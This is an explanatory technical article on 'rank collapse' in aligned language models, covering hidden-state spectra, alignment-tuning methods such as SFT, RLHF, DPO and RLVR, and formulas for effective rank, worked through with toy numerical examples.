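# Rank collapse in the representations of aligned language models: what it would mean and how to measure it

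## Hidden states, their spectrum and alignment tuning

A large language model represents each piece of text it processes as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. After the first phase of training, developers usually tune the model to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. Does that tuning leave the model using fewer directions in that space, and if so, has the model lost anything?

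Researchers often call such a narrowing "rank collapse", a phrase with several senses. Here it means that, on the same texts, a tuned model's internal states use far fewer directions in practice than they did just before the tuning. The definition relies on a little linear algebra, and the word "tuning" needs some care because the common methods train on quite different signals.

### From tokens to hidden states

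A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 96). In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

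Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. If $h_0$ is the embedding, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right).$$

A token's hidden state, or activation, at layer $\ell$ is the vector $h_\ell$. The formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, justifies this omission because, for a fixed input, most of layer normalisation folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a change of overall scale.

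After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities for the next token. The model can therefore make different predictions after two passages only if their final hidden states differ.

Room in the residual stream may be scarce. Its dimension d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and Elhage and colleagues compare these dimensions to memory or bandwidth. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below have about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results. If room is scarce, a model that stopped using many of its directions would be giving up something valuable. But it might instead be dropping distinctions that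 matter for imitating web pages and hardly matter for answering questions, and we can't tell which from scarcity alone.

### The activation matrix

To study these directions, a researcher runs a set of texts through the model, records one hidden state per text at a chosen layer, and stacks these states as the rows of an activation matrix. With M texts, the matrix has M rows and d columns. The example below uses invented numbers for four texts and a model with d = 3.

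| Text | Hidden state of the last token | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | 8, 5, 2 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Two plus two equals | 6, 7, 2 | 1, 3, 0 |
| Dear hiring manager, | 4, 1, 2 | −1, −3, 0 |
| Water boils at | 2, 3, 2 | −3, −1, 0 |

Studies often use the hidden state of the last token. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) takes it from the final layer, because that vector directly determines the next-token prediction and draws on the whole preceding context. Other studies use every token, or a middle layer. These choices give different matrices, which may not change in the same way.

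The right-hand column shows the centred matrix. Centring subtracts the average hidden state, which is (5, 4, 2) in the toy example, from each text's hidden state. This moves the centre of the cloud of points to the origin and leaves only the differences between the texts.

### A cloud with long and short axes

Plotted as points, the four centred rows all lie in a plane, because the third number never varies. Within that plane, the points spread farther along the diagonal on which the first two numbers rise together than across it.

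Covariance puts numbers on this shape. The covariance of two columns is the average product of their centred entries. For the first two columns that is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The covariance of a column with itself is its variance, here 5 for each of the first two columns and 0 for the third. Writing F for the centred matrix, the full table of covariances is

$$C = \frac{1}{M}F^{\top}F = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 3 & 0\\ 3 & 5 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

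The eigenvectors of C point along the axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its axis. Here the eigenvalues are 8, 2 and 0, so the long diagonal accounts for 80 per cent of the total variance, the short diagonal for 20 per cent, and the third direction for none.

Singular values give the same information straight from the matrix F, with no need to compute C. Each singular value measures the total extent of the points along one axis: square the positions of all the points on that axis, add them up, and take the square root. The toy matrix has singular values √32 ≈ 5.66, √8 ≈ 2.83 and 0. The link between the two sets of numbers is exact:

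$$\lambda_i = \frac{s_i^2}{M},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a covariance eigenvalue and $s_i$ the matching singular value of the centred matrix. So 32/4 = 8 and 8/4 = 2. Many statistics programs divide by M − 1 instead, which would give 10.67 and 2.67. The shares stay at 80 and 20 per cent, so the choice has no effect on any measure that depends only on shares.

If someone computes shares from the singular values without squaring them, the same cloud splits 67 to 33 instead of 80 to 20, so it looks rounder. Skipping the centring makes it look less round. The average vector then counts as a direction of its own, the strongest direction takes about 95 per cent of the total, and the number of non-zero singular values rises from two to three. Each of these figures is valid, but they are not comparable because they are calculated differently.

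The spectrum is the ordered list of eigenvalues or singular values. It drops steeply when the cloud of points is shaped like a needle or a pancake, and is flat when the cloud is closer to a ball. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which is 2 for the centred toy matrix. This count is of little use for a real model, because small variations in every direction keep almost all the values slightly above zero. Researchers therefore use an effective rank, which can be defined by several formulas and measures how many directions carry an appreciable share of the variance.

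Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get the same behaviour from the model. Such a rotation changes the individual columns of the activation matrix but leaves the spectrum the same, because it turns the cloud of hidden states without changing the lengths of its axes.

The choice of texts matters more. Four texts can reveal at most three directions once the average is subtracted, however large d is, because M centred points span at most M − 1 dimensions. Li and colleagues say their spectral measures need roughly 10,000 samples. The kind of text matters too. Even with the same model, a set containing only sums would give a different cloud from one that also contained letters and recipes, so a spectrum always describes a model together with the texts run through it.

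### What the tuning methods train on

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn such a model into an assistant. Alignment tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to follow instructions, human preferences or safety rules.

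**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example answers. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the training usually ignores errors in predicting the user's prompt. SFT also teaches the chat template, the special markers that show where a user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Datasets vary widely in size. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used around 10,000 examples, whereas *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe for post-training, used 939,344 prompts. Learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights, are typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining.

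In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give the chosen answer a higher score r than the rejected one. They usually model the probability of preferring the chosen answer as $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a lead of 2 points means a probability of 0.88. In the common design, the reward model is itself a language model with a small linear layer on top, which computes the score from the final hidden state. The main model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards answers that score well. A penalty with weight β keeps the main model's output probabilities near those of a reference model, normally the model from which this stage began. The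 penalty does not directly limit how the hidden states move.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same kind of chosen and rejected pairs but needs no separate reward model and no freshly written answers. For each pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for it, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers. At the start the two models agree and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.626. What counts is the gap between the two shifts, so the loss can also fall while both answers become less likely,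 provided the rejected one drops further. The pairs need not come from human judges either: Lambert and colleagues created most of their preference data synthetically, by comparing the outputs of language models.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** rewards a model when its answer to a problem passes a program's check, rather than relying on a judgement of quality. If the problem is to sum all primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. For code, it runs unit tests. Lambert and colleagues, who named the method, applied it to mathematics and to instructions that a simple rule can verify, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

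RLVR is post-training, but it is not preference tuning. The two are easily confused because RLVR often uses the same optimisation algorithm as RLHF, but its reward depends on whether an answer is correct, not on anyone's preference. Lambert accordingly divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning (which covers RLHF and DPO) and RLVR. An RLVR run may also pass over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, compared with one or two passes in typical SFT, and many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty that keeps the model near its reference. If hidden states narrowed during such a run, that would be evidence about the effects of training on checkable answers, but it would be little evidence about the effects of training on human preferences.

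This matters most for finished models, which have usually been through several methods in turn. Tülu 3 runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, so a comparison between its pretrained base and its final version mixes three effects, which could cancel out. The team released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage, so researchers can measure the stages separately. Most developers do not release these intermediate checkpoints. Some recipes also combine signals within one stage. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used both verifiable rewards and reward models for general preferences. By 2026 several developers were also training specialist models separately and then distilling them into a single model, which learns from the specialists' outputs. For such a model, "before and after alignment" has no obvious meaning unless the researcher specifies which two checkpoints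 are being compared.

Any of the four methods can adjust all of a model's weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a pair of small matrices beside each one. The product of each pair is the change to that weight matrix. The developer caps the rank of this change in advance, often at 8 or 16, but the cap does not apply to the hidden states.

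## What "rank collapse" could mean

LoRA limits the rank of a change in the weights. Researchers usually use "rank collapse" to describe the model's vectors instead, and they have applied the phrase and its near-synonyms to at least four kinds of narrowing. Each concerns a different matrix, so a model can show one without the others.

| What narrows | Rows of the matrix | What shrinks |
|---|---|---|
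| Tokens of one text | Hidden states of all the tokens in a single text | The differences between tokens, from layer to layer |
| A cone of vectors | Embeddings of the whole vocabulary, or hidden states of randomly chosen tokens | The angles between vectors |
| Class clusters | Last-layer activations of labelled training examples | The spread of examples around the average of their class |
| Variance across texts | Hidden states from many different texts | The number of directions with an appreciable share of the variance |

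### Tokens of one text growing alike

In work on transformers, the phrase goes back to a proof about attention. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) studied a transformer with no MLPs and no skip connections, the links through which each layer adds to the residual stream. It proved that the token vectors of a text converge on one shared vector as the text passes through more layers. The matrix of hidden states then has identical rows, so its rank is 1.

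The cause is averaging. Attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens of the text, which draws them closer together. Once the tokens are similar, the attention weights become nearly the same for all of them, and so the next layer gives every token nearly the same average. For a layer with one attention head, the bound is

$$\lVert \text{res}(X_{\ell+1})\rVert \le \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\,\lVert \text{res}(X_{\ell})\rVert^3,$$

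where res(X) is what remains after subtracting the best-fitting shared vector from every row, β limits the size of the layer's weights, and $d_{qk}$ is the width of the vectors that attention compares. If the factor in front equals 1, a deviation of 0.1 shrinks to at most 0.001 after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three.

Working transformers have skip connections, which largely prevent the collapse. Dong and colleagues ran 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through three language models of the time, BERT, Albert and XLNet. When they removed the skip connections, the token vectors converged rapidly. More recently, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) proved that for almost every input that falls short of full rank, adding attention's output to the existing vectors raises the rank, even without an MLP. This rules out an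 exact collapse in nearly all cases, but the tokens could still be very similar, because exact rank counts every direction, however faint.

Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026) still use the weaker version. In *ShiftRAG*, a system that retrieves documents to help a model answer questions, they apply "rank collapse" to the concentration of a text's token vectors in the deep layers of ordinary language models. They measure it with effective rank and also call it a "narrow cone", which is historically a separate idea. Entropy collapse, in which attention concentrates on too few tokens, is a related concept. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) treats it as distinct from rank collapse and shows how the strength of the skip connections and the scale of the initial weights can prevent both.

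This kind of collapse happens across the network's layers, within a single pass over one text. It can occur in a model with random weights, so finding it doesn't by itself show that tuning has changed anything.

### Vectors in a narrow cone

The cone was first observed in word embeddings. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to translate English into German and examined its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary item. They compared rows by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Nearly every pair had a positive cosine, so the embeddings clustered in a cone instead of spreading out around the origin.

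Gao and colleagues traced this to rare words. Their model used the same matrix to embed input words and to score candidate output words, so each training step moves the correct word's embedding towards the current hidden state and pushes all the others away from it. More than 90 per cent of the words in their data had a frequency below 1 in 10,000, so training pushes a typical word's embedding away from almost every hidden state and rarely pulls it towards one. The embeddings of rare words therefore drift in much the same direction. A penalty on cosine similarity widened the cone and improved translation by about one point on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation.

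*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found cones in hidden states too. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the states of randomly chosen words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. GPT-2 had no alignment tuning, so a cone in a tuned model may have existed before the tuning.

Knowing that hidden states lie in a cone also tells us little about how many directions they use, because cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. If every hidden state contains the same large vector, all the cosines will be near 1, even if the states vary around that vector in many directions.

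### Class clusters shrinking to points

Neural collapse is a pattern in the last-layer activations of classifiers. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports it in image classifiers that were trained further after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The experiments used three network designs and seven datasets. Activations of images from the same class shrank towards their class average, while the class averages moved apart, approaching equal lengths and equal angles between them. With C classes, the cosine between any two averages, measured from the overall average, approaches −1/(C − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes.

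When ten equal-sized classes have collapsed completely, their representations vary equally in nine directions and not at all in the rest. The effective rank can therefore drop from hundreds to nine while the classes become easier to tell apart. Papyan and colleagues reported that accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial noise improved as the classes collapsed. But it is doubtful that the collapse caused these improvements. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on new data, including after transfer to another task.

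The idea fits language models badly. It needs class labels, and the obvious label for a passage is its next token. An equally spaced arrangement of 50,000 tokens would need 49,999 dimensions, far more than most hidden states have. (Neural collapse is also unrelated to "model collapse", the decline of generative models trained on generated data, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out.)

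### Variance across texts, and the working definition

The remaining sense concerns the activation matrix built from many texts. Li and colleagues tracked its effective rank during pretraining and called an early fall "representational collapse". *Logic Before Language* (2026), a study of models trained first on formal proofs, uses the same measure and interprets a lower value as variance concentrated in fewer dominant directions.

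Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, apply the idea directly to tuning. They run one fixed set of texts through every checkpoint in a chain of tuning stages and define collapse as a measurable increase in "concentration or homogeneity" on those texts. This broad definition covers hidden states that use fewer directions, hidden states that point in more similar directions, subject areas that become harder to separate, overconfident predictions, and LoRA updates that keep reusing the same directions. Any of these could occur without the others, so using one name for all of them can cause confusion.

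From here on, rank collapse refers only to a large fall in the effective rank of a tuned model's activations, compared with those of the checkpoint it was tuned from, on the same texts. The activations are centred unless stated otherwise.

The comparison with the starting checkpoint matters because a low value in a finished model might predate tuning. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and found that batch size and weight decay, two routine pretraining settings, strongly affect the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. They recommend comparing such measures only between models with matched training. A tuned model and its starting checkpoint share all of their pretraining, so they are about as well matched as two models can be.

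Kulkarni and colleagues also give a reason to measure activations rather than a convenient weight matrix. In their models, the effective rank of the final-layer hidden states varied little with the training settings and correlated only weakly with the effective rank of the unembedding matrix.

Using the same texts for both checkpoints ensures that any difference comes from the model. Centring prevents a shared vector from looking like a loss of directions. The definition requires no class labels or changes to the network, so it applies to any open-weight model for which both checkpoints exist.

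One weakness of this definition is that "large" has no agreed threshold. Another is that one number for a whole set of texts can miss a narrowing confined to one part of it. For example, if only refusals become more similar, and refusals make up 2 per cent of the rows, the overall number may barely change. Liu and colleagues therefore look separately at prompts, early and late parts of responses, reasoning and refusals. The main weakness is that the definition does not settle whether a fall is harmful. Liu and colleagues likewise say that their own term does not imply that a model has lost all ability.

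### Four changes to a set of hidden states

How much can a fall in effective rank reveal? Imagine hidden states that vary independently along 100 directions, with an average of zero and a variance of 1 in each direction. The participation ratio is a convenient version of effective rank for this purpose because one can work it out by hand:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

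With 100 eigenvalues of 1, it is 100²/100 = 100. Now apply one of four changes to every hidden state.

| Change | Participation ratio, centred | Participation ratio, uncentred | Original states recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply one direction by 10 | 3.9 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Delete one direction | 99 | 99 | No |
| Add the same vector, of length 10, to every state | 100 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Rotate all the states together | 100 | 100 | Yes |

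**Amplifying** one direction by a factor of 10 multiplies its variance by 100. The participation ratio becomes (100 + 99)²/(100² + 99) = 39,601/10,099, or about 3.9, so by this measure the model now uses about four directions instead of 100. The entropy-based effective rank falls less, to about 20. Both measures show a large collapse even though no information is lost, since dividing that direction by 10 restores every state exactly.

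Deleting one direction by setting it to zero leaves 99 eigenvalues of 1, so the ratio falls by only 1 per cent, from 100 to 99²/99 = 99. But if that direction alone encoded whether the user had written in French, no later computation on these states could recover that information.

**Shift.** Centring removes the added vector, so the centred ratio stays at 100. Without centring, the vector counts as a direction with a strength of 101, against 1 for each of the others, and the ratio drops to (101 + 99)²/(101² + 99) ≈ 3.9. The added vector also pulls the states into a cone, raising their average cosine similarity from 0 to about 0.5, not far below what Ethayarajh measured in the middle layers of GPT-2.

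**Rotating** the representations leaves the spectrum unchanged, so the ratio remains 100 with or without centring. But if the later layers keep their old weights, they will read the wrong directions, and the model will probably produce nonsense. An unchanged effective rank therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still behaves as it did before.

Effective rank measures how evenly variance is spread over directions, not how much information the hidden states keep. A harmless change can therefore reduce it by 96 per cent, and a destructive one by only 1 per cent.

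Trained models contain something very like the amplify case. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied the marker that many models place at the start of every text. In the middle layers, its hidden state can grow to 1,000 or more times the length of the others. If one token out of 1,000 is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, it supplies 99.9 per cent of the total squared length, and the text's uncentred matrix is nearly rank 1. When the researchers blocked the MLP output that inflates the marker in Llama 3 8B, the normalised entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

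The dominant direction here contains no information about the text. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, so an opening marker's hidden state is the same whatever follows it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that these compressed middle layers give the best results on embedding tasks, which use hidden states to compare or classify texts.

### Information that survives but fades

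The delete case is rare if it means strictly that two different prompts get the same state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer with random initial weights has probability zero of giving two different prompts the same last-token state after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models, including the instruction-tuned Phi-4-mini-instruct, and found no two identical. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the states at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

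If "information" means that different prompts remain distinguishable in principle, tuning will almost never destroy it, whatever happens to the effective rank. This is a weak requirement, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and sets no minimum distance between two states.

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how close two final states can get. If a model's information about position fades with distance, the final states of a sequence and a copy with its last token repeated once more become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so at some length the difference vanishes. Barbero and colleagues connect this to failures they saw in practice. When they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row was about 300 digits long. The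 two results are compatible, since a distance can be above zero and still too small for the computer to represent.

The same limits weaken the verdict on the amplify case. A faint direction is recoverable on paper, but three things can make it useless to the model:

- Limited precision can erase it. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the only values available between 128 and 256 are whole numbers. A variation of 0.3 around an entry of 150 rounds away to nothing.
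- Layer normalisation can shrink it. Suppose that one direction is amplified 1,000 times instead of 10. Normalisation brings the typical state back to its old length, which leaves the other 99 directions at about a hundredth of their former strength. Cirrincione proved that layer normalisation preserves exact rank under mild conditions, but exact rank is blind to this kind of fading.
- Later nonlinear steps can ignore it. A gap of 1 between two attention scores makes one weight 2.7 times the other, whereas a gap of 0.01 makes them differ by 1 per cent.

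More training could repair the last two by enlarging the weights that read the faint directions. Until then, the information is present in the hidden state but has almost no effect on what the model does.

### Narrow representations and narrow outputs

People also use "collapse" for a model whose answers have become repetitive. Repetitiveness is a property of outputs, and two hypothetical models show how weakly it can be related to the hidden states.

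The first model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but a different answer to each of 10,000 prompts. It has no variety per prompt, yet its hidden states across prompts can spread evenly over thousands of directions. With exact arithmetic, they could also fit in two dimensions. If each answer is a single token, the 10,000 unembedding vectors could lie on a circle, and a hidden state pointing along any one of them would give that token the highest score. A wide range of answers therefore doesn't prove that the effective rank is high.

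The second model's final hidden state is the zero vector for every prompt. Every token in the vocabulary then gets a score of zero, and the softmax gives all tokens equal probability. With 50,000 tokens, the output entropy is 15.6 bits, the highest possible. The hidden states have no variance in any direction, so their participation ratio is undefined (0/0). The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that ordinary training would produce such a model with probability zero, but the example shows that outputs can be varied even when hidden states are not.

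A simpler change can narrow a model's outputs without altering its hidden states. Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, which give the first a probability of 73 per cent. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by 10 raises the scores to 20 and 10, and the first token's probability to 99.995 per cent. The model is now almost deterministic, but the spectrum of its activations is unchanged. Evidence about answers therefore cannot replace a measurement of the activations. This applies to the near-complete collapse onto default positions that *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports for GPT-4.1 mini after DPO.

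## Measures of effective rank

Suppose that a centred activation matrix has covariance eigenvalues of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Five directions carry variance, and one carries most of it. The number of directions the matrix uses can be anything from 1.67 to 5, depending on the formula, and researchers have called nearly all of these answers "effective rank".

The total variance is 10, so the shares of variance are $p = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, which are 2.45, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Only proportions matter, because multiplying every hidden state by the same number changes none of the measures below.

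### Counting directions

The exact rank of the example is 5. Because exact rank includes even a direction that varies only through rounding error, numerical software counts only the singular values above a threshold. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, give a common rule:

$$\sigma_k > \sigma_1 \times \max(M, d) \times \epsilon,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and ε is about $10^{-7}$ for 32-bit numbers. With 10,000 texts and d = 4,096, the threshold is a thousandth of the largest singular value, or a millionth of the largest eigenvalue. With 100,000 texts it rises to a hundredth, so adding texts can lower the count. The rule serves to weed out rounding errors, and a direction that passes it may still be far too faint to matter. Some researchers set a higher threshold by hand, such as 1 per cent of the largest singular value. In the example the small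 singular values are 41 per cent of the largest, so any threshold below that gives a rank of 5 and any threshold above it gives 1.

Another measure counts how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach a fixed share of the variance. The running totals here are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent, so four directions hold 90 per cent of the variance, but reaching 99 per cent takes all five. This count is useful for compressing the hidden states because it gives the number of directions to keep for a given error.

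The count at 90 per cent is a rather crude measure of narrowing. If the first eigenvalue fell from 6 to 5.99, the count would jump from four to five. A much more even spectrum, with four directions at 22.5 per cent each and a fifth at 10 per cent, also gives four. The count also depends on the cut-off. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, calls cut-offs of 80 or 90 per cent simple and often arbitrary rules of thumb. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives an example from the covariance of a model's gradients, not its hidden states. In a sample from Mistral-7B, 64 directions held 90.9 per cent of the total and 128 held 99.2 per cent, so moving the cut-off from 90 to 99 per cent would roughly double the rank.

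### Entropy effective rank

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that changes smoothly, so that an algorithm could minimise it. They treat the shares as if they were probabilities, compute their Shannon entropy, and exponentiate it:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Entropy is largest when the shares are equal. With n equal shares it is log n, so its exponential is n. For an uneven spectrum, the exponential is the number of directions with equal shares that would have the same entropy. The example has an entropy of 1.23 and an effective rank of 3.41. Ecologists have long used the same formula to measure diversity. A wood in which 60 per cent of the trees are oaks and four other species make up 10 per cent each has an "effective number of species" of 3.41.

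Roy and Vetterli also interpret the number concretely, adapting a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell. If we draw R independent vectors from a cloud with these variances and multiply together one component from each, an exact description of such products needs $5^R$ coefficients, one for every way of choosing a direction from each vector. When R is large, roughly $3.41^R$ coefficients are enough to make the error negligible, so each vector contributes 3.41 significant directions on average.

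The hidden states in the example vary in all five directions, and discarding any one direction loses at least a tenth of the variance, so they don't lie in a space of three or four dimensions. Del Giudice gives the similar example of an ellipsoid that has an effective dimension of exactly 2 but looks nothing like a flat disc. The measure also depends only on straight directions, so hidden states spaced evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2, even though the angle alone is enough to locate each one.

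The base of the exponential has to match the base of the logarithm. The entropy of the example is 1.77 bits, and $2^{1.77}$ is again 3.41, but $e^{1.77}$ is 5.9, which is impossible for a matrix of rank 5. Some papers report a normalised entropy, which is the entropy divided by its largest possible value. A normalised entropy of 0.5 in a space of 1,000 dimensions corresponds to $1000^{0.5}$, or about 32 directions, though a reader might easily take it to mean 500.

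### Singular values or their squares

Roy and Vetterli (2007) define the shares with singular values, as $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$. For the activation matrix, their definition gives one share of 0.38 and four of 0.155, and an effective rank of 4.59. For the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, it gives an effective rank of 3.41.

Taking square roots evens out the shares, so the effective rank computed from singular values is always at least as large as the one computed from eigenvalues. The two can differ greatly when the spectrum has a long tail. For example, if a model with d = 4,096 has eigenvalues that fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a shape that trained networks often approximate, its entropy effective rank is about 3,140 on singular values and 431 on eigenvalues. Depending on the formula, a paper could correctly report that this model uses three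 quarters of its directions or a tenth of them.

The name RankMe now refers to both versions. Garrido and colleagues introduced it for the entropy of the singular values, with a tiny constant added to each singular value's share of the total for numerical stability. Li and colleagues, in their study of pretraining and post-training, use it for the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues. Converting one value into the other requires the full spectrum.

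RankMe was a tool for choosing between image models without labelled data. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 such models with five methods and compared RankMe with the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the models' outputs. Within a method, higher rank generally went with higher accuracy. This is because a linear classifier can raise the rank of its input by at most one, so a badly collapsed representation limits what the classifier can separate. But Garrido and colleagues found that high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they warn against using RankMe to compare models trained by different methods. That warning arguably applies to comparing a language model before and after RLHF.

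The eigenvalue version is the better choice for hidden states because an eigenvalue is the variance along a direction, and Campbell's result concerns vectors whose variances are used to compute the entropy. From here on, "effective rank" means the exponential of the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues unless stated otherwise.

### Participation ratio and stable rank

The participation ratio, defined earlier from the eigenvalues, has a simpler form in terms of shares:

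$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

If one direction holds 60 per cent of the variance and four others hold 10 per cent each, the participation ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The 0.4 is the chance that two units of variance picked at random belong to the same direction, $0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2$. With $k$ equal directions that chance would be $1/k$, so these five directions are equivalent to 2.5 equal ones.

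*Differential Functionalism* (2026), which calls the participation ratio "effective rank", interprets it as the exact rank with a penalty for uneven eigenvalues. If the r non-zero eigenvalues have mean μ and variance s², the participation ratio is $r/(1 + s^2/\mu^2)$. In the example, the five non-zero eigenvalues have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so the participation ratio is 2.5. Small eigenvalues hardly affect the participation ratio because it is calculated from their squares, so a researcher may learn little from it about whether many directions with small eigenvalues have disappeared.

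Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\lVert F \rVert_F^2}{\lVert F \rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1} = \frac{1}{p_1}.$$

In the example, the stable rank is 10/6 ≈ 1.67. It measures only how dominant the strongest direction is. Two eigenvalues of 6 and 4 give the same stable rank as the example's five, and so would one eigenvalue of 6 with a thousand small ones that add up to 4. For that reason, Del Giudice advises against using it to estimate dimensionality. That advice is fair if a paper reports no other measure, but alongside another one, stable rank is useful for showing whether a single direction caused a fall in effective rank.

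### One family of averages

Several of these measures are the same formula with a different setting. In 1961 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi generalised Shannon's entropy with a parameter α, called the order. The exponential of Rényi entropy is

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Order 0 gives the exact rank, because every non-zero share raised to the power 0 is 1. Order 2 gives the participation ratio. The formula is undefined at order 1, where its exponent divides by zero, but it approaches the entropy effective rank as α approaches 1. As α grows without limit, it approaches the stable rank.

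Each of these measures is one divided by an average of the directions' shares of the variance, where each direction is weighted by its own share. In the example, one direction has a share of 0.6 and four have 0.1 each. The weighted arithmetic mean is 0.6 × 0.6 + 4 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.4, so the participation ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5. Measures of other orders use other kinds of mean.

| Order α | Kind of mean | Mean share | Effective rank | Top direction's part of the sum of $p_i^\alpha$ |
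|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmonic | 0.20 | 5 | 20% |
| 1 | Geometric | 0.29 | 3.41 | 60% |
| 2 | Arithmetic | 0.40 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 5 | Fourth-power | 0.53 | 1.89 | 99.9% |
| ∞ | Maximum | 0.60 | 1.67 | 100% |

The last column shows why higher orders give more weight to the leading directions. The top share is six times each of the others. Squaring the shares raises that ratio to 36, and taking the fifth power raises it to 7,776, so the small shares soon contribute almost nothing to the sum. Orders below 1 reduce the ratio, which gives the weak directions more weight.

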